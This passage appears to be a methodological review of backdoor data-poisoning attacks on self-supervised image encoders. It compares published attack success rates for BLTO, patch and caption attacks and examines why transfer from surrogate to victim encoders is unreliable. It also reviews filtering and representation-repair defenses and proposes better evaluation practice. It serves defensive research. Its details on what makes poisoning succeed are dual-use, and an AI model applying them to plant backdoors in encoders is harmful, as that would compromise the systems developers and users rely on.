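Even an attack without a surrogate can depend on assumptions about the victim. In the Noisy Alignment paper, Chen and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, training method, optimizer or learning-rate schedule. But to calculate the best layout for the poisoned pictures, they have to assume that the victim crops pictures at random, and they simplify the crops to squares. Random cropping is a safe assumption for most contrastive training, but the attack almost completely failed when they made the crops much larger.

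Testing one mismatch at a time can hide how much several would cost together. Suppose the trigger works on a picture when its pull toward the target class outweighs the picture's own features, and that the margin varies from picture to picture along a bell curve. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Phi\Big(m - \sum_i d_i\Big)$$

where $m$ is the average margin in a matched test, $d_i$ is what mismatch $i$ takes away from it, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If $m$ is 2.05, the matched ASR is 98 percent. If every mismatch takes away 0.5, one mismatch lowers the ASR to 94 percent, two to 85, three to 71 and four to 52. All four do equal damage to the margin, but the first costs 4 points and the last costs 19.

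These numbers are invented, and real mismatches could cancel out or make each other worse instead of simply adding up. But the example shows why losing only a point or two from a score near 100 percent is weak evidence that a mismatch is harmless.

### Forecasting the attack success rate

An attacker can train their own victim encoder with the surrogate's method, measure the ASR, and hope for a similar result on an encoder trained by someone else. The nine surrogate-victim pairs that Sun and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 show how well this would have worked.

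| Surrogate | ASR on a victim with the same method | Average ASR on the other two methods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimSiam | 84.6% | 93.0% | +8 |
| BYOL | 76.4% | 73.0% | −3 |
| SimCLR | 91.5% | 83.1% | −8 |

Across the six mismatched pairs, the matched score differed from the actual ASR by 6.7 points on average and 13 at most. All the scores in this experiment were fairly close together, so guessing the average of the whole table every time would have been off by only about 8 points, although the attacker could not know that average in advance.

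The matched score also wouldn't have helped much in choosing a trigger. The BYOL surrogate's trigger had the lowest score and was in fact the weakest. But an attacker who went by this score would have chosen the SimCLR surrogate's trigger over the SimSiam surrogate's, and lost 10 points on the other methods.

These pairs are an easy case because they share a dataset, a target class and a type of network. Another team's victim models are closer to an unknown training run. Using Sun and colleagues' scores to predict those in the Noisy Alignment paper would have given an average error of 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet-100 for the three methods both teams tested.

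The largest miss was on SimSiam victims trained on ImageNet-100, where the original ASR was 98.58 percent and the re-test's was 31.6 percent. The six researchers behind the re-test, working with a seventh, later ran BLTO on the same combination and got an ASR of 87.2 percent. This was one of the backdoored encoders they built to test the detector for triggered pictures introduced in *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026).

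The settings listed for the two experiments agree closely. Both used a ResNet-18, 300 epochs of training, a batch size of 512, blur, a linear classifier, about 650 poisoned images and the hundred classes from the original patch attack. Both also reached 65.7 percent accuracy on clean images.

The attack mostly worked on the DEFUSE victim even though only half of the target class was poisoned, as in the re-test. This makes it less likely that the re-test's low score came mainly from partial poisoning, which had been the most plausible explanation. Blur, the smaller network and the linear classifier can't explain the low score by themselves either.

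The target class and the trigger generator are now better candidates. The target in DEFUSE was the lorikeet, while the Noisy Alignment paper doesn't name BLTO's target. Neither paper explains how the researchers obtained the generator. The identical accuracy could also mean that both papers measured the same encoder, in which case they can only have differed in how they triggered or counted the test pictures. But two training runs could easily agree to a tenth of a point by chance.

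Four papers give results for BLTO on SimSiam and ImageNet-100. Sun and colleagues reported about 99 percent, DEFUSE reported 87 percent, Dai and colleagues reported roughly 80 percent across methods, and the Noisy Alignment re-test found 32 percent. Because the other three are high, the 32 percent now looks more like an exception. A forecast for a fifth team would still have to allow for almost anything between 30 and 100 percent.

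### Does the ranking of victims carry over?

Even if the exact ASR is hard to predict, surrogate tests might still show which training methods are more vulnerable. BYOL provides the best evidence. With the default SimSiam surrogate, it had the highest ASR of the three main methods on all three of Sun and colleagues' datasets, and again on both datasets in the re-test. If the order were random each time, the same method would come first in all five comparisons about once in 81 tries.

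The five comparisons aren't independent, though, because the original test probably used one trigger per dataset for all victims. BYOL's lead in the CIFAR-10 re-test was only 0.3 points. The re-test also implies that BYOL had the highest clean-encoder rates, so BYOL encoders may be easier to fool whether or not they are poisoned.

The ranking also depends on the surrogate. When Sun and colleagues tuned the trigger on SimCLR instead of SimSiam, BYOL dropped to last, 9 points behind SimSiam. A developer doesn't know which surrogate an attacker will use, so BYOL's usual first-place ranking isn't a good reason to avoid it.

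SimSiam's rank is even less stable. In the original tests it was last on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but second on ImageNet-100, while in the re-test it was second on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet-100. The newer score of 87.2 percent would have put it ahead of every method in the ImageNet-100 re-test, including BYOL at 77.6. A developer who switched to SimSiam because of its last place would have relied on a result that the same researchers didn't reproduce.

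### What high and low scores can establish

Surrogate tests are better at showing that some risk exists. At its default strength, BLTO has worked far more often than chance on every undefended victim with published results, except at the low temperatures in Sun and colleagues' doubtful table. Even the 32 percent success rate on ImageNet-100 is about thirty times chance. It's reasonable to conclude that an encoder trained in a similar way on a similar amount of data could be vulnerable.

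One carefully measured high score is enough to show that an attack can work on a certain kind of victim, while a low score may only mean that the attacker's trigger was poor. For example, the 87 percent score shows that SimSiam victims are less safe than the 32 percent score alone might suggest.

The uncertainty is a real obstacle for attackers, who usually get one chance to poison a collection and can't check the result until the encoder is in use. A trigger that reaches 99 percent in one setup may reach only 32 percent in another. But this shouldn't reassure a developer much if many attackers are able to try.

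Without a clean-encoder control, a high score also can't show whether removing the poison would help.

### Variation in attacks with no surrogate

Colored patches aren't optimized on a surrogate, so a mismatch with one can't explain any variation in their success. In Saha and colleagues' original tests on MoCo v2, the share of patched images classified as the target class ranged from 8 to 81 percent across five pairs of target class and patch. If BLTO's success varies half as much between target classes, testing one class per dataset gives little evidence about the others.

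A defense test in the DEFUSE paper suggests that repeated training adds more variation. Chen and colleagues used several detectors to filter poisoned images out of a training set, then measured the patch attack on encoders apparently trained on the remaining images. Each detector could remove up to a tenth of the data.

| Filter | Share of the poison removed | ASR afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 51.2% |
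| DBCL | 8.5% | 70.9% |
| DeDe | 12.2% | 68.7% |
| PatchSearch | 23.1% | 58.1% |
| DEFUSE | 43.8% | 49.1% |
| PatchSearch with an extra classifier | 98.3% | 0.9% |
| DEFUSE with an extra classifier | 99.8% | 0.1% |

Removing nearly all the poisoned images stopped the attack, as expected for a fixed trigger. But the attack success rate rose by as much as 20 points after 9 to 23 percent of them were removed, even though having fewer poisoned images shouldn't strengthen a backdoor.

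The simplest explanation is that the ASR varies this much between training runs. The filters may also have removed many clean images of the target class, which would make the poison a larger share of the class. The table has only one score per filter, so it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a difference of 10 or even 20 points between two single runs is weak evidence that a setting matters.

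BLTO isn't in this table, so it doesn't show how much of that attack would survive the filtering.

### From 130,000 pictures to hundreds of millions

The largest training set in BLTO's published transfer tests is ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs, roughly 3,000 times as many. Poisoning 1 percent of a dataset that size would take 4 million images.

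Class coverage would be even harder to match. Suppose one in a thousand of the 400 million pictures shows a truck. An attacker who poisoned 1,300 of them, as many as in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet-100 test, would cover only about 0.3 percent of the class, compared with 10 to 100 percent in BLTO's default tests. With so little poison and almost 400,000 clean truck pictures to learn from, the encoder might not learn to associate the trigger with the class at all.

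However, attacks on encoders like CLIP can need much less poison. Chen and colleagues cite an attack by Carlini and Terzis as evidence that poisoning 0.001 percent of the training data can be enough, which would be 4,000 of CLIP's training pairs. But that attacker also writes the captions, so we can infer little from it about poisoning images alone.

Two papers from 2026 report high attack success on large pretrained encoders. *DEFUSE* covers CLIP, while *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests a different defense on DINO and CLIP encoders. The attacker's access matters more than the encoder's size when interpreting these success rates.

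| Attack | Encoder | How the backdoor got in | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLTO (*DEFUSE*) | ResNet-18, SimSiam | Poisoned pictures, training from scratch | 87.2% |
| Caption attack (*DEFUSE*) | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | Poisoned pairs, fine-tuning | 95.2% |
| CTRL (*DEFUSE*) | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | Poisoned pairs, apparently fine-tuning | 63.6% |
| Seven attacks, including BLTO (*The Platonic Defense*) | DINO, ViT-B/16 | Further training that the attacker controls | 99.18% on average |

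Chen and colleagues made the CLIP victims in *DEFUSE* by fine-tuning OpenAI's finished encoders for ten epochs on 50,000 pairs, 500 of which were poisoned. This is a realistic danger for a developer who adapts a public encoder with pictures from the web. However, the poison made up 1 percent of the fine-tuning data, and the encoder trained on it repeatedly at the end of its training. The same 500 pairs would be about one in 800,000 of the pairs in CLIP's original data. High success after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that an attacker could poison the original training.

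*The Platonic Defense*, which reports the DINO result, assumes an attacker who controls the training and releases the finished encoder. Chen and colleagues trained pretrained models further on small poisoned subsets, directly optimizing the representations of triggered pictures while preserving the encoder's normal behavior. The 99.18 percent result therefore belongs with attacks that tamper with an encoder's weights, such as INACTIVE. It isn't evidence that BLTO's poisoned pictures would have the same effect on a modern vision transformer in someone else's training run.

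### Would larger encoders make better surrogates?

*The Platonic Defense* also makes an argument relevant to transfer, based on the Platonic representation hypothesis that large encoders trained in different ways come to represent the world similarly. Chen and colleagues measured how much eight models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, overlap in which images they place near each other. The overlap was substantial despite different architectures and training objectives, but there was very little between untrained versions of the same networks.

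If this similarity grows with scale, surrogate tests might become more reliable for large encoders. A trigger that imitates a truck's features on one encoder should then produce more truck-like features on others, even without poisoned training data. An attacker could tune the trigger on any good public encoder.

The agreement concerns ordinary pictures, though, and may not hold for triggered ones. The defense relies on this difference. It compares the suspect encoder's representation of a picture with those of two trusted encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, and repairs the representation if they don't fit together. The defense would fail if the trigger also fooled the trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving backdoored inputs to the trusted encoders in a four-encoder version, and the attack success rate reached 100 percent when all four were affected.

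In the main test, the defense lowered the average ASR of the seven attacks from 99.18 to 3.43 percent. Even if BLTO accounted for all the remaining successes, its ASR would be at most 24 percent, so its trigger can't have reliably fooled both trusted encoders in the way needed to survive the repair. That maximum is far below the 80 to 90 percent that Chen and colleagues reported for BLTO on clean CIFAR-10 encoders in the Noisy Alignment paper, and closer to the lower rates implied for ImageNet-100.

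This evidence is indirect because the repaired representation combines three encoders and the paper doesn't describe how the researchers tuned the trigger. Researchers could measure the transfer directly by feeding the same triggered pictures to unmodified DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 encoders and counting how often a classifier picks the target class. This would need no new encoder training.

### What an informative evaluation would report

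A better evaluation would fix the trigger first, then train victims drawn at random from a pool of realistic training runs with different methods, networks, datasets and augmentations. Several mismatches would then occur together, as they would for a real attacker. Four methods, three networks, three datasets, two sets of augmentations and five target classes give 360 combinations, but a random sample of 20 would be informative.

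For example, suppose we tune a separate trigger for each of the 20 victims, and all 20 triggers exceed an ASR of 50 percent. Then we could be 95 percent confident that this would happen in at least 86 percent of the runs in the pool, since $0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$. This forecast would apply only to runs like those in the pool, so it would be most useful if the pool consisted of recipes that developers use, including newer methods and larger training sets.

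Researchers also have to divide their computing budget between target classes and repeated runs. If the ASR varies between classes with a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$ and between runs with $\sigma_r$, the standard error of the average over $K$ classes with $R$ runs each is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{KR}}$$

leaving out the small error from the choice of test pictures. With invented values of 20 points for classes and 10 for runs, ten runs on one class give an error of 20 points. Two runs on each of five classes cost the same and give an error of 9.5. More classes are usually the better investment, but at least some need repeated runs so that readers can see how large the variation between runs is.

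Each result should come with enough detail for another team to reproduce it and find out why their own score differs:

- **Matched victim:** the ASR on a victim that shares the surrogate's settings, with the same target class and amount of poison.
- **Clean encoder:** the ASR of the same trigger on an encoder trained with the victim's recipe but without poison. One such encoder can serve for every trigger and target class, so this control costs less than it seems.
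- **Fixed trigger:** the ASR of a trigger that nobody tuned, as a rough check on how easy the victim is to backdoor.
- **Amount of poison:** the number of poisoned pictures, the poisoning rate and the class coverage, since each can change while another stays the same.
- **Data sources:** where the tuning pictures and the reference images came from, and whether any of them were also in the victim's training set.
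- **Trigger:** the generator itself, its tuning settings, and the trigger's strength both in training and at test time.
- **Training settings:** every augmentation, the temperature where there is one, the training length, and the ASR at the end of training as well as after any fine-tuning.

The generator belongs on this list because it could help explain differences like the one between the two SimSiam results, 32 and 87 percent. With both generators, another team could run each on the other experiment's encoder and find out within hours whether the trigger or the training caused the difference.
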